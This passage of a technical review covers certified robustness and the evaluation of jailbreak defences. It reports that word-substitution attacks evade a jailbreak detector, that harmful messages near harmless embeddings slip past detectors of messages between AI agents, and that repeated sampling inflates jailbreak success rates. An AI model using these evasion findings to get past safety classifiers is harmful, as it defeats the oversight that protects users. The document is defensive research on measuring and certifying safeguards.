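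One could instead measure distance between embeddings of whole sentences. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) describes a tension in designing these embeddings. Paraphrases should be close together, but "a red car and a blue dog" should be far from "a blue car and a red dog", which uses the same words. A model that only averages fixed word embeddings gives the last two phrases identical representations, so no classifier applied to those representations can tell the phrases apart.

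### Why attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

Most language models are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different tokens. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. In the standard version, the weights depend on dot products between vectors. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that this version has no finite Lipschitz constant in any ℓp distance, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

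Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. The new value of token i is an average of all the values xⱼ, with weights proportional to exp(xᵢ · xⱼ). Take the tokens 0, 100 and −100. For the first token, every product is 0, so the weights are equal and the average is 0. If that token changes to 0.001, the products become almost 0, 0.1 and −0.1. The weights become about 0.33, 0.37 and 0.30, and the average jumps to about 6.7.

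The output moves more than 6,000 times as far as the input. The slope at 0 grows with the variance of the tokens. Spreading the other two tokens ten times as far apart makes the slope about 100 times as large, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for every spread.

The constant becomes finite if the inputs stay within a bounded range. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the missing global constant is not a significant limitation in practice, because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. This shows that some constant exists, but a certificate also needs the constant to be small. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that the bound for standard attention grows with the length of the text and the size of the input vectors.

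Kim and colleagues also designed L2 attention, an alternative whose weights depend on the distance between tokens. Its Lipschitz constant is finite over all inputs, but their ℓ2 bound on that constant still grows roughly as √N · log N for a text of N tokens. The bound is about 20 times as large for 10,000 tokens as for 100.

### Transformers with an enforced bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers that keep a known Lipschitz bound throughout training. They modified the attention layers and the shortcuts around them so that each has a finite bound, and they limited the singular values of the weight matrices. One of their methods lowers the singular values that are too large and leaves the small ones almost unchanged, so the matrices don't have to be orthogonal.

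The table shows the bound and the share of held-out tokens that each model predicts correctly.

| Model | Text | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million parameters | Shakespeare | below 2 | 60% |
| 145 million parameters | Internet text | below 10 | 21.2% |
| 145 million parameters | Internet text | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.4% |
| Unconstrained baseline | Internet text | none | 39.4% |

The bounds use the root mean square of a vector's coordinates as its length, so they match ℓ2 constants only when the input and output have the same number of coordinates.

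A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless for certification. Even with a margin of 10, the certified radius would be below 10⁻²⁶³, too small for a 32-bit number to represent. The bound combines the worst case of every component, but the model behaves far better in practice. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained baseline. A certificate can't rely on such measurements, so certifying a larger radius requires proving a tighter bound, as with the layer-by-layer bounds for image networks.

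The model with a bound below 10 could have useful radii in embedding space, but it predicts only slightly more than half as many tokens correctly as the baseline. Its radii would cover changes in wording only if they also exceeded the distances between tokens.

### A safety classifier with a contracting state

Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, avoids attention by using a state-space model. This kind of model reads token embeddings one at a time and keeps a short list of numbers, its state. The simplest version updates the state x with each new embedding u and computes a score s at the end:

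xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ and s = C x_T + D u_T.

The classifier labels a text toxic if s is positive. The attacker may change every coordinate of every embedding by at most δ.

Let ‖A‖ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A, which is the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of multiplying by A. Let rₜ be the largest change the attacker can cause in any coordinate of the state after t tokens. The update multiplies the earlier change by at most ‖A‖, and the new token adds at most δ‖B‖, so

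rₜ ≤ ‖A‖ · rₜ₋₁ + δ‖B‖.

The attacker can't change the starting state, so r₀ = 0. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives

rₜ ≤ δ‖B‖ · (1 + ‖A‖ + ‖A‖² + … + ‖A‖ᵗ⁻¹).

If ‖A‖ is below 1, the sum in brackets never exceeds 1/(1 − ‖A‖). The change in the state is therefore at most

δ‖B‖ / (1 − ‖A‖),

however long the text is. The score can change by at most ‖C‖ times this amount, plus δ‖D‖. If the score is further than that from zero, the answer cannot change.

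The state update is a strict contraction, but the classifier as a whole need not be, just as a contraction in an encoder or its head doesn't bound the other. If ‖B‖ = ‖C‖ = 1 and D = 0, this bound on the classifier's constant is 10 for ‖A‖ = 0.9 and 1,000 for ‖A‖ = 0.999.

Thapliyal trained a small model of this kind on online comments of up to 64 tokens, with a state of 8 numbers. Training with a penalty whenever ‖A‖ exceeded 1 gave a final ‖A‖ of 0.999, compared with 1.091 without the penalty. The table shows what share of the comments it classified correctly each model certifies, using 600 held-out comments.

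| δ | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.0002 | 48.6% | 31.0% |
| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 0% |

These shares leave out misclassified comments, so certified accuracy would be lower. One passage of the paper gives 68% instead of 59% for the first row.

To interpret the radii, Thapliyal measured the distances between the embeddings of related words. A δ of 0.0001 is well below the average distance between a word and its misspelling. A δ of 0.001 is large enough to span the distance between the closest synonyms. The improvement from 41% to 59% therefore applies to changes smaller than a typical typo.

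For toxic comments that the model classifies correctly, the average score is only 0.14. Thapliyal concludes that larger margins would help more than a stronger contraction. But the penalty stops once ‖A‖ reaches 1, so the experiment barely tests stronger contractions. After 64 tokens, the sum in the bound is about 62 for ‖A‖ = 0.999 and only 10 for ‖A‖ = 0.9. But a smaller norm also makes the model lose information about earlier words faster. With ‖A‖ = 0.9, a word read 50 tokens earlier keeps at most about 0.5% of its original effect on the state.

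### Is the contraction condition necessary?

Thapliyal also claims that the condition is necessary: if ‖A‖ is 1 or more, the interval of possible states grows without limit as the text gets longer. A small example disproves this. Let

A = [0, 2; 0, 0],

with B the identity matrix. The first row adds up to 2, so ‖A‖ = 2. The update moves twice the second coordinate into the first and sets the second to zero before adding the new token. After one token, each coordinate can be off by δ. After two, the first can be off by 2δ + δ = 3δ and the second by δ. The third token gives the same result, because the earlier error in the first coordinate has disappeared. The interval stays at 3δ forever, while the claim predicts growth at least as fast as 2ᵗ.

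The norm measures the most that A can stretch a change in a single step. Whether the interval stays bounded over long texts depends on repeated applications of A, and in this example applying A twice gives zero. A norm below 1 is enough to keep the interval bounded, but it isn't required. The paper's introduction correctly makes a weaker claim, that the formula δ‖B‖/(1 − ‖A‖) only works when ‖A‖ is below 1.

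The paper's method of computing the interval can also overstate its width, although Thapliyal calls the result exact for linear models. The method tracks a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate separately, so it does not account for how errors in the two coordinates cancel. Suppose A = [0.5, 0.5; −0.5, 0.5], again with B the identity. The tracked limits widen by δ with every token, reaching 64δ after 64 tokens. But repeated multiplication by A rotates and shrinks the earlier changes, so neither coordinate can be off by more than 4δ. The method's certificates are still valid, but it can fail to certify texts that are safe.

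The experiments don't settle the matter either, because the reported results conflict. In one passage, the model without the penalty certifies nothing at δ = 0.0001 once texts reach 32 tokens, but in another it certifies 42.1% at 64 tokens, which is close to the figure in the table.

### The larger jailbreak detector

Thapliyal then built a larger detector with 54,049 parameters to flag jailbreak prompts. It reads token embeddings from Mamba-130M, a small language model. The theorem covers only the toy model, so the results for this detector are empirical.

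The detector flagged 100% of the attacks in six fixed families based on JailbreakBench, a collection of 100 harmful requests. Its training data included 100 requests from the same benchmark, so this result is weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar requests. On two other collections, it detected 99.4% and 98.8% of harmful requests. At the default threshold, it also flagged 55.7% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects such as security and medicine. At a stricter threshold, it flagged only 1.0% of these questions and still detected 99.0% of the attacks.

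Adaptive attacks, which respond to the detector's scores, did much better. On 30 direct requests, attacks that replaced words succeeded 93% of the time when the attacker could see only the score, and 100% with full access to the detector. Neither attack succeeded on requests wrapped in a jailbreak template. An attack counted as successful if the detector no longer flagged the prompt, which doesn't establish that a language model would have answered it.

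An attack that changed the embeddings by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm lowered the average score on 20 direct requests only from 3.681 to 3.675 and never evaded the detector. The detector was therefore stable against the kind of change that embedding certificates describe, but replacing whole words defeated it almost every time.

A much simpler method detected harmful requests as well or better. Thapliyal averaged each prompt's token embeddings and trained a logistic regression, which classifies by a weighted sum, on the averages. Its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, was 1.0 on all three collections, compared with 0.993, 0.981 and 0.947 for the detector.

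The logistic regression can have a formal certificate. If every embedding coordinate changes by at most δ, so does every coordinate of the average, and the regression's score changes by at most δ times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. This certificate is exact and holds for any text length. Thapliyal argues that the larger detector has the advantage because it can have a formal certificate and the regression can't, but the paper has no theorem for that detector.

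### Verifying a guardrail's last layer

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of calculation to examine guardrail classifiers, which screen a language model's inputs or outputs for harmful content. They run 10,000 toxic texts through a classifier, record the representations just before its last layer, and draw boxes around those representations instead of measuring distances between texts. They then check whether the last layer labels every point in each box as harmful.

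The check is quick because the last layer computes a weighted sum. Suppose the score is 2x₁ − x₂, a positive score means "harmful", and the box contains every x₁ from 0.2 to 0.6 and every x₂ from 0.1 to 0.5. The smallest x₁ and the largest x₂ give the lowest score, 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the box contains a point that the classifier labels harmless.

Kezins and colleagues found such points for classifiers built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, both with a single box and with several smaller ones. A point in the box need not correspond to any real text, so this alone doesn't prove that the classifier misses toxic messages. But some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes had scores between 0.002 and 0.070 on a scale from 0 to 1, far below the classifiers' thresholds. A box containing one of those texts was bound to fail, and running the classifier on the texts would have revealed the same errors.

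The boxes also missed many toxic texts. For the Llama classifier, a single box contained only 23% of held-out toxic texts, and several smaller boxes contained at most 28%. The classifier's harmful region was hard to describe with boxes even though it labelled 98.5% of 200 test texts correctly.

A second method replaces the boxes with bell curves fitted to the representations and calculates what share of the curves the classifier labels harmful. The share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its share to 100% but cut its accuracy on the test texts from 90% to 70.5%. Like the knowledge-continuity bound, these percentages describe random draws and don't limit what an attacker can do.

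### Certificates counted in edits

A certificate can also count changed tokens instead of measuring embedding distances. Abad Rocamora and colleagues presented certificates counted in edits at ICLR 2025. The margin theorem also applies when distance is the number of edits. Suppose that inserting, deleting or replacing one token changes a classifier's vector of scores by at most 0.3 in ℓ2 norm. If the margin is 1.0, the predicted class cannot change with fewer than 1.0/(0.3 · √2) ≈ 2.36 edits, so the certificate covers two edits.

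Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, adapt randomized smoothing to measure changes to a request by the number of tokens replaced. Their system repeatedly hides most of the request's tokens at random, uses a language model to classify each remaining fragment as safe or unsafe, and takes a majority vote. They also train the model to classify requests from fragments.

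If an attacker replaces r of the N tokens and each fragment shows k of them, some fragments contain none of the replacements. The share of such fragments is

P₀ = (number of ways to choose k from N − r) / (number of ways to choose k from N).

These fragments are the same as before the attack, so the attacker can influence at most 1 − P₀ of the votes. The leading answer's share p₁ can fall by that amount, while the other answer's share p₂ rises by the same amount. The majority answer is therefore safe if

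p₁ − p₂ > 2(1 − P₀).

The paper prints a different condition, p₁ − p₂ > 1 − 2P₀. The right-hand side is too small by 1, so the condition can certify predictions that an attack can change. Suppose a request has 20 tokens and each fragment shows 10. One replaced token appears in half the fragments, so P₀ = 0.5, and the printed condition certifies any lead above zero. With a vote of 60% to 40%, the replacement could switch every fragment containing it to the other answer. If the original vote was also 60% to 40% among the fragments without that token, the leading answer would fall to 30%.

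Under the corrected condition, even a unanimous vote certifies a request only if P₀ is above 0.5. Each fragment must therefore show fewer than half the tokens to certify a single replacement. If each fragment shows 2 of 20 tokens, a unanimous vote certifies up to five replacements, but the model must judge the request from two tokens.

Cheng and colleagues report that their method reduced the success rate of a gradient-based attack on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the system remained useful on 94.1% of harmless requests. This empirical result doesn't depend on the printed condition. The certificate covers only token replacements, because an inserted token shifts every token after it. A paraphrase that replaces most of a request is also outside the certified radius.

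### Paraphrases measured in two embeddings

A paraphrase can be close to the original in one model's embedding and far away in another's. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) analyse this mismatch in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*. A reference embedding measures whether two sentences mean the same thing, and the attacked classifier has its own representation of each sentence. The attacker looks for a change to the sentence that barely moves it in the reference embedding but moves it far in the classifier's representation.

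Suppose replacing some formal words moves a sentence by 0.10 in the reference embedding and by 0.2 towards the classifier's decision boundary, while reordering its clauses moves it by 0.02 in the embedding and by 0.4 towards the boundary. The ratios of boundary movement to embedding movement are 2 and 20, so reordering the clauses gives the attacker ten times as much movement towards the boundary for the same apparent change in meaning.

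For small changes, the analysis treats rewording as a continuous direction u. Matrices A and B describe how the classifier's representation and the reference embedding respond. The squared movements are uᵀAu and uᵀBu, and the worst ratio is

λ* = max uᵀAu / uᵀBu.

The square root of λ* is a local Lipschitz constant for the map from the reference embedding to the classifier's representation. If the representation is a distance γ from the decision boundary, no paraphrase within γ/√λ* in the reference embedding can change the classifier's answer, as long as the linear approximation holds. This is the margin theorem for a two-class score, with the distance between inputs measured by apparent meaning.

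That radius is usually too cautious, because the largest movement may be parallel to the boundary. If K is the largest movement directly towards the boundary per unit of reference distance, the radius becomes γ/K. In the paper's experiments, √λ* was typically about 5 to 11 times K, depending on how the researchers modelled rewording.

They tested the analysis on FinBERT, a classifier of financial news, with up to 40 generated paraphrases of each sentence. At the largest distances considered, the linear model predicted that 97% of sentences could get a different answer, but the search over real paraphrases found such changes for 39%. The gap arises partly because there were few paraphrases and partly because the approximation overstates how far a real paraphrase moves the representation.

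The predicted radius was better at ranking sentences. In 91% of comparisons, a sentence with a successful paraphrase within the median distance had a smaller predicted radius than a sentence without one. The predicted radii also correlated at 0.58 with the distances at which answers changed. That correlation is meant to include only sentences whose answer was changed by some paraphrase, but it covers 184 of 185 sentences, which is hard to reconcile with the 39%.

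Even an exact radius would rely on the reference embedding to judge meaning, as any certificate in a learned distance does.

Smoothness can also guarantee that an attack succeeds. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (2026) proves this for detectors that screen messages between AI agents. Suppose a detector accepts messages with a score of at least 0, gives every harmless message at least 0.5, and has a Lipschitz constant of 2. It must then accept any message whose embedding is within 0.25 of a harmless message's embedding, including any harmful message an attacker can write that close.

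### The defence trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, use continuity to prove a limit on defences that rewrite prompts before a language model reads them. Let f(x) measure how harmful the model's response to prompt x is, and call a prompt safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. A defence D turns each prompt into another prompt. The theorem states that D cannot have all three of these properties:

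- It is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It makes every prompt safe, so f(D(x)) is always below τ.

The theorem assumes that f is continuous, that both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it doesn't split into separate pieces.

The proof starts with a prompt z at the edge of the safe region, which exists because the space is connected. At this prompt f(z) = τ, and there are safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. The defence leaves those safe prompts unchanged, so by continuity it also leaves z unchanged. Therefore f(D(z)) = f(z) = τ, which is not below the threshold. The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

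The failure at z may be harmless. Suppose prompts are numbers from 0 to 1, f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The defence D(x) = min(x, 0.5) is continuous, leaves safe prompts unchanged and never produces a score above 0.5. It violates the third property only because the theorem counts a score of exactly 0.5 as a failure. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the result has no practical importance if responses at the threshold are benign.

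Lipschitz constants extend the result to prompts near z. If f has constant L and D has constant K, then

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L · K · ‖x − z‖.

Prompts close to z therefore stay close to the threshold after rewriting, but they may end up on the safe side. The paper's proof that some stay above the threshold requires harmfulness to rise steeply near z but change slowly in the direction in which the defence moves prompts. The defence min(x, 0.5) does not meet this condition because it moves prompts straight back towards safety.

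Bhatt and colleagues tested this stronger result on a map of 82 kinds of prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 66 of them unsafe. They built a smooth defence that moves prompts nearly perpendicular (89.5 degrees) to the direction that reduces harm fastest. The theorem predicted that three kinds would stay unsafe, and all three did. This confirms the calculation for a defence designed to meet the theorem's conditions, but a developer would have little reason to build such a defence.

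### Do real defences meet the assumptions?

Real prompts are finite strings of tokens, so the space they form is not connected. There may be no prompt exactly at the threshold, and a defence can treat two neighbouring prompts differently and still be continuous. Bhatt and colleagues correctly reply that measured scores can always be extended to a continuous function on a connected space, but the problem point z may then lie between real prompts, where no user can submit it.

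They also prove a version for finite sets. A defence that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes all others safe must map two different prompts to the same one, because it maps each unsafe prompt to a safe prompt that also maps to itself. This discards information about the original request, but it doesn't let any harmful prompt through.

Most filters are not continuous either. A filter that passes a prompt when its score is below 0.5 and otherwise replaces it with a fixed harmless prompt satisfies the other two properties. Its output jumps at the threshold, as a classifier's does when it picks the highest score. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, discontinuous defences that could move a prompt up to eight steps on the map made all 66 unsafe kinds safe.

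Slightly relaxing the rule that safe prompts stay unchanged is also enough. In the example with numbers from 0 to 1, the defence D(x) = 0.9 · min(x, 0.5) is continuous, never produces a score above 0.45, and changes safe prompts by less than 0.05. Whether such a small change matters to users depends on how it alters the wording, which the theorem doesn't describe.

The theorem also requires the defence to always return a prompt and never refuse one. A system that can refuse may pass safe prompts unchanged and block the rest. Bhatt and colleagues exclude such systems from their result, along with output filters, human review, and training the model itself to behave safely.

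## When can two robustness percentages be compared?

Two robustness percentages can be meaningfully compared only if they measure the same quantity, on the same kind of inputs, against attackers with the same options, and differ by more than sampling error. Published figures often fail at least one of these conditions. On CIFAR-10, for example, LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 81.7%, while the leading network on the main public leaderboard has 75.28% accuracy under attack. These figures don't show which network is more robust.

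### One model, ten percentages

Suppose a classifier labels 88 of 100 test images correctly. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, it certifies 62 of the correct answers and 5 of the 12 wrong ones. At 72/255, it certifies 45 correct answers.

Researchers then run four attacks on each of the 88 images, with a limit of 36/255 in ℓ2. One quick attack changes 8 answers. The four attacks together succeed 30 times, on 14 different images. With a limit of 8/255 in ℓ∞ instead, they change 57 answers.

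| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 88/100 | 88% |
| Certified accuracy, ℓ2 36/255 | 62/100 | 62% |
| Certified answers, right or wrong, ℓ2 36/255 | 67/100 | 67% |
| Certified share of correct answers, ℓ2 36/255 | 62/88 | 70% |
| Certified accuracy, ℓ2 72/255 | 45/100 | 45% |
| Accuracy under the quick attack, ℓ2 36/255 | 80/100 | 80% |
| Accuracy under all four attacks, ℓ2 36/255 | 74/100 | 74% |
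| Accuracy under all four attacks, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 31/100 | 31% |
| Attack success rate per image, ℓ2 36/255 | 14/88 | 16% |
| Attack success rate per attempt, ℓ2 36/255 | 30/352 | 9% |

All ten figures are correct, so a developer who advertises 80% and a critic who reports 31% may be describing the same model. Even "attack success rate at ℓ2 36/255" can mean 16% or 9%, or 26% if the researchers also count the 12 images that the model got wrong before any attack.

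### Two leading results on CIFAR-10

The 81.7% is LipNeXt's certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, while the 75.28% is an empirical result at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 73.71% at that ℓ∞ radius. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the record to 75.28% by modifying a trained network so that internal values close to their average over the training images are replaced with that average. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists this as the best result among 98 models, none published after 2024.

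Each radius allows some changes that the other excludes. Changing every colour value by 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, about twelve times LipNeXt's certified radius. But changing a single colour value by 36/255 is within LipNeXt's radius and far outside the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. So neither percentage is an upper or lower bound on the other, even for the same network.

Each figure does give a bound on its own network's robust accuracy in the other distance. LipNeXt's certificates cover every ℓ∞ change up to about 0.65/255, so its robust accuracy at that radius is at least 81.7%. An ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74 contains every change that the attacks on the other network could make, so that network's robust accuracy at ℓ2 1.74 is at most 75.28%. These bounds still don't rank the two networks, because they apply at very different radii.

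Two percentages that use the same distance can still be hard to compare if one is empirical and the other is certified. In ℓ2, Amini and colleagues report 87.28% empirical accuracy at radius 0.5, while LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at 108/255, or about 0.42. A better attack could lower the 87.28%, and LipNeXt's true robust accuracy at 0.42 could be anywhere from 55.8% to its clean accuracy of 92.7%. Running the same attacks on both networks at the same radius would give two comparable empirical figures.

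The clean accuracies can be compared directly because they involve no attacker or radius. They are 92.7% for LipNeXt and 93.6% for the network with 75.28% accuracy under attack.

### Rankings that reverse with the radius

Two certified accuracies in the same distance can still give a misleading ranking if they cover only one radius. Hu and colleagues list these CIFAR-10 results for 1-Lipschitz networks trained without generated images:

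| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| SLL | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| AOL | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |

The order at 108/255 is the reverse of the order on clean images. AOL has the lowest clean accuracy of the ten networks in the full comparison, and the highest certified accuracy at 108/255. If accuracy falls linearly between the listed radii, AOL overtakes LipNeXt at about 89/255. The better choice depends on how much an attacker can change the image, so a fair comparison includes certified accuracy at several radii.

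The LipNeXt model in the table beats LiResNet on clean images and at each of the three radii, so the choice among those radii doesn't affect which model ranks higher.

Training data can matter more than the type of layer. BRONet certifies 42.5% at 108/255 when trained without generated images, which is lower than AOL's 49.0%, and 54.5% when trained with them. Someone choosing a network to use can compare the 54.5% with the 49.0%, but that comparison doesn't establish whether BRO layers work better than AOL layers, because the training data differ as well.

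*Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, tests models at several radii in each of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances. One of its central claims is that this exposes worst-case failures that a test in a single distance misses. But it uses different attacks for each distance, so a higher accuracy in ℓ2 than in ℓ∞ may only mean that the ℓ2 attacks were weaker.

### Figures from different networks or test sets

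A clean accuracy and a certified accuracy describe a trade-off only if they belong to the same network. LipNeXt's 57.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet and its 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1 come from separately trained models, so together they don't describe any single network. It is also easy to mix figures from different models with randomized smoothing, because each noise level gives a different classifier.

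A robustness percentage depends on the test set as well as the network. Hu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter LipNeXt design twice, once on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and once on 400 of them. Using 400 classes instead of 1,000 raised the share of images certified at radius 1 from 21.1% to 30.0%, and clean accuracy from 40.2% to 51.7%. The task is easier with fewer classes because there are fewer wrong answers to confuse with the right one. Comparing the 30.0% with another network's result on the full dataset would therefore give LipNeXt an advantage of almost nine points that comes from the easier task.

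Testing on a small random sample of the test set makes the result less precise, though it doesn't make the task easier. The quick-start example for RobustBench, the leaderboard's software library, loads only 50 CIFAR-10 images and uses a model with a listed accuracy of 59.53% under attack. On 50 random images, the same model would typically score between about 46% and 73%, a range too wide for ranking models, although 50 images are enough to demonstrate the software.

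### AutoAttack and RobustBench

RobustBench addresses many of these problems for images by fixing the dataset, distance, radius and attack for each of its leaderboards. Its standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks, some of which use the network's gradients and others only its outputs. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four.

A robustness percentage depends on the attack used to measure it. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, accuracy tends to be about 1 point higher under a 40-step gradient attack, which takes less compute, than under AutoAttack. For weak defences, accuracy under AutoAttack can be far below the original claim, and four published defences on RobustBench's 2020 leaderboard scored less than 2%.

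A fixed attack makes results comparable, but it can't exploit each defence's particular weaknesses. RobustBench therefore restricts which models it accepts, to keep out defences that merely make gradient attacks fail. It also invites researchers to submit results from stronger or adaptive attacks. The restrictions still leave some doubt about *MeanSparse*, because its averaging step blocks gradients wherever it replaces a value. An attack designed for that step might undo part of the 1.57-point gain.

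The leaderboards leave out certified accuracy. They cover image changes of bounded ℓ2 or ℓ∞ size and common corruptions, but not attacks that search for a harmful rotation or recolouring. A high rank is therefore weak evidence of robustness to these semantic attacks, which certificates also miss.

In July 2026, Bunzel examined all 186 models on four of the leaderboards. The table shows each group's average accuracy under attack and its average loss of clean accuracy compared with two kinds of ordinary network.

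| Leaderboard | Models | Accuracy under attack | Loss against the best ordinary network | Loss against a similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

These averages don't show that the ImageNet models are more robust than the CIFAR-100 models, since the ImageNet attacks are allowed to change each value only half as much. The two right-hand columns show that the loss attributed to robustness also depends on which ordinary network is used for comparison. The loss relative to the best ordinary network includes the effects of differences in design and training data. The comparison with a similar design is better for isolating the effect of robust training,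 though for about half the models Bunzel had to use a related design rather than the same one.

Bartoldson and colleagues also found in a human study that some attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original labels, so the gap between a score at ℓ∞ 8/255 and 100% overstates the room for improvement. Their separate analysis of how accuracy grows with model size and data predicts a ceiling near 90%. By that estimate, the record of 75.28% is about 15 points below the limit.

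### Four collections of harmful requests

Language models have no standard equivalent of the 8/255 radius. Researchers test jailbreaks on lists of harmful requests that differ in content, size and scoring method.

AdvBench (Zou et al., 2023) has 520 requests written by a language model. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) has a broader set that includes requests for copyrighted text, requests that refer to a supplied document, and requests about an image. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) has a smaller set and pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) contains requests with specific answers that a person can check.

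| Benchmark | Harmful requests | Origin | Usual judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | A language model | A search for refusal phrases |
| HarmBench | 510, of which 110 include images | Written by hand; 200 are modelled on AdvBench and a 2023 competition | A trained classifier, plus text matching for copyright |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 55 new, 27 from HarmBench or the competition, 18 from AdvBench | Llama-3-70B with written instructions |
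| StrongREJECT | 313 | About 70% new, 10% from AdvBench, the rest from other sources | A language model that scores usefulness from 0 to 1 |

AdvBench is repetitive. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions, almost 5% of its prompts, so a model that handles this one topic badly can lose almost five percentage points.

The mix of requests can also change an attack's success rate when everything else stays the same. Chao and colleagues tested PAIR, an attack that uses one language model to write jailbreaks for another, against Vicuna. The attack succeeded on 58% of JailbreakBench's new requests, 83% of those from AdvBench and 81% of those from HarmBench or the competition. They suggest the rates differ because the sources cover different topics.

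### Shared requests and claims of transfer

Of JailbreakBench's 100 requests, 45 come from older collections, so success on both JailbreakBench and those collections is not fully independent evidence. Thapliyal trained a jailbreak detector on all 100 requests and describes its results on AdvBench and HarmBench as zero-shot transfer, meaning success on a new collection without further training. But the training data may have included up to 18 of the AdvBench requests and 27 of the HarmBench requests.

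The shared requests are too few to explain the high detection rates. The detector missed 3 of 520 AdvBench requests and 5 of 400 HarmBench requests. Even if it caught every shared request, removing them leaves the detection rate at 99.4% on AdvBench and lowers it from 98.8% to 98.7% on HarmBench.

Similar requests are a bigger concern, because removing exact copies leaves them in place. HarmBench's 200 standard requests are written in the style of AdvBench and the competition, and AdvBench contains many near-duplicates. The results therefore show that the detector works on other, similar requests. A stronger test of transfer would remove close paraphrases as well as copies, then add requests from a source that none of these benchmarks used.

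### Two conditions for comparing attack success rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, researchers must specify what counts as success, which harmful goals they want to cover, and what the attacker may do. Comparing two rates is meaningful if two conditions hold:

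- **Conceptual coherence:** comparing the two underlying probabilities would answer the question.
- **Measurement validity:** each reported rate accurately measures its probability.

One published comparison fails the condition of conceptual coherence. Huang and colleagues reported that their attack on Llama 2, which varies the settings for generating text, succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request. But they generated 392 responses to each request for their attack and picked the most promising one, while they generated only one for GCG. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance of success per response gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

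Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, using a setting that made its responses highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of a jailbreak's apparent success can come from asking repeatedly.

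The comparison of LipNeXt's 81.7% with the leaderboard's 75.28% fails the same condition. Both figures may be accurate, but they estimate different quantities.

Measurement validity can fail when the requests aren't harmful, because a high success rate on them doesn't show that a model is unsafe. The list of 160 "harmful" requests includes one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering its ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be acceptable in two.

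### How the judge changes the rate

A judge makes two kinds of error: it counts some harmless responses as successful attacks and misses some real successes. If α is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected reported rate is

t · α + f · (1 − α).

Chao and colleagues measured these errors for six judges on 300 responses, using the majority vote of three experts as the correct answer. The table shows the formula's results for four of the judges.

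| Judge | Failures counted as successes | Successes missed | Reported rate if the true rate is 10% | Reported rate if the true rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 64.2% | 9.1% | 67% | 78% |
| HarmBench classifier | 26.8% | 12.7% | 33% | 57% |
| Llama-3-70B | 11.6% | 5.5% | 20% | 53% |
| Llama Guard | 9.0% | 60.9% | 12% | 24% |

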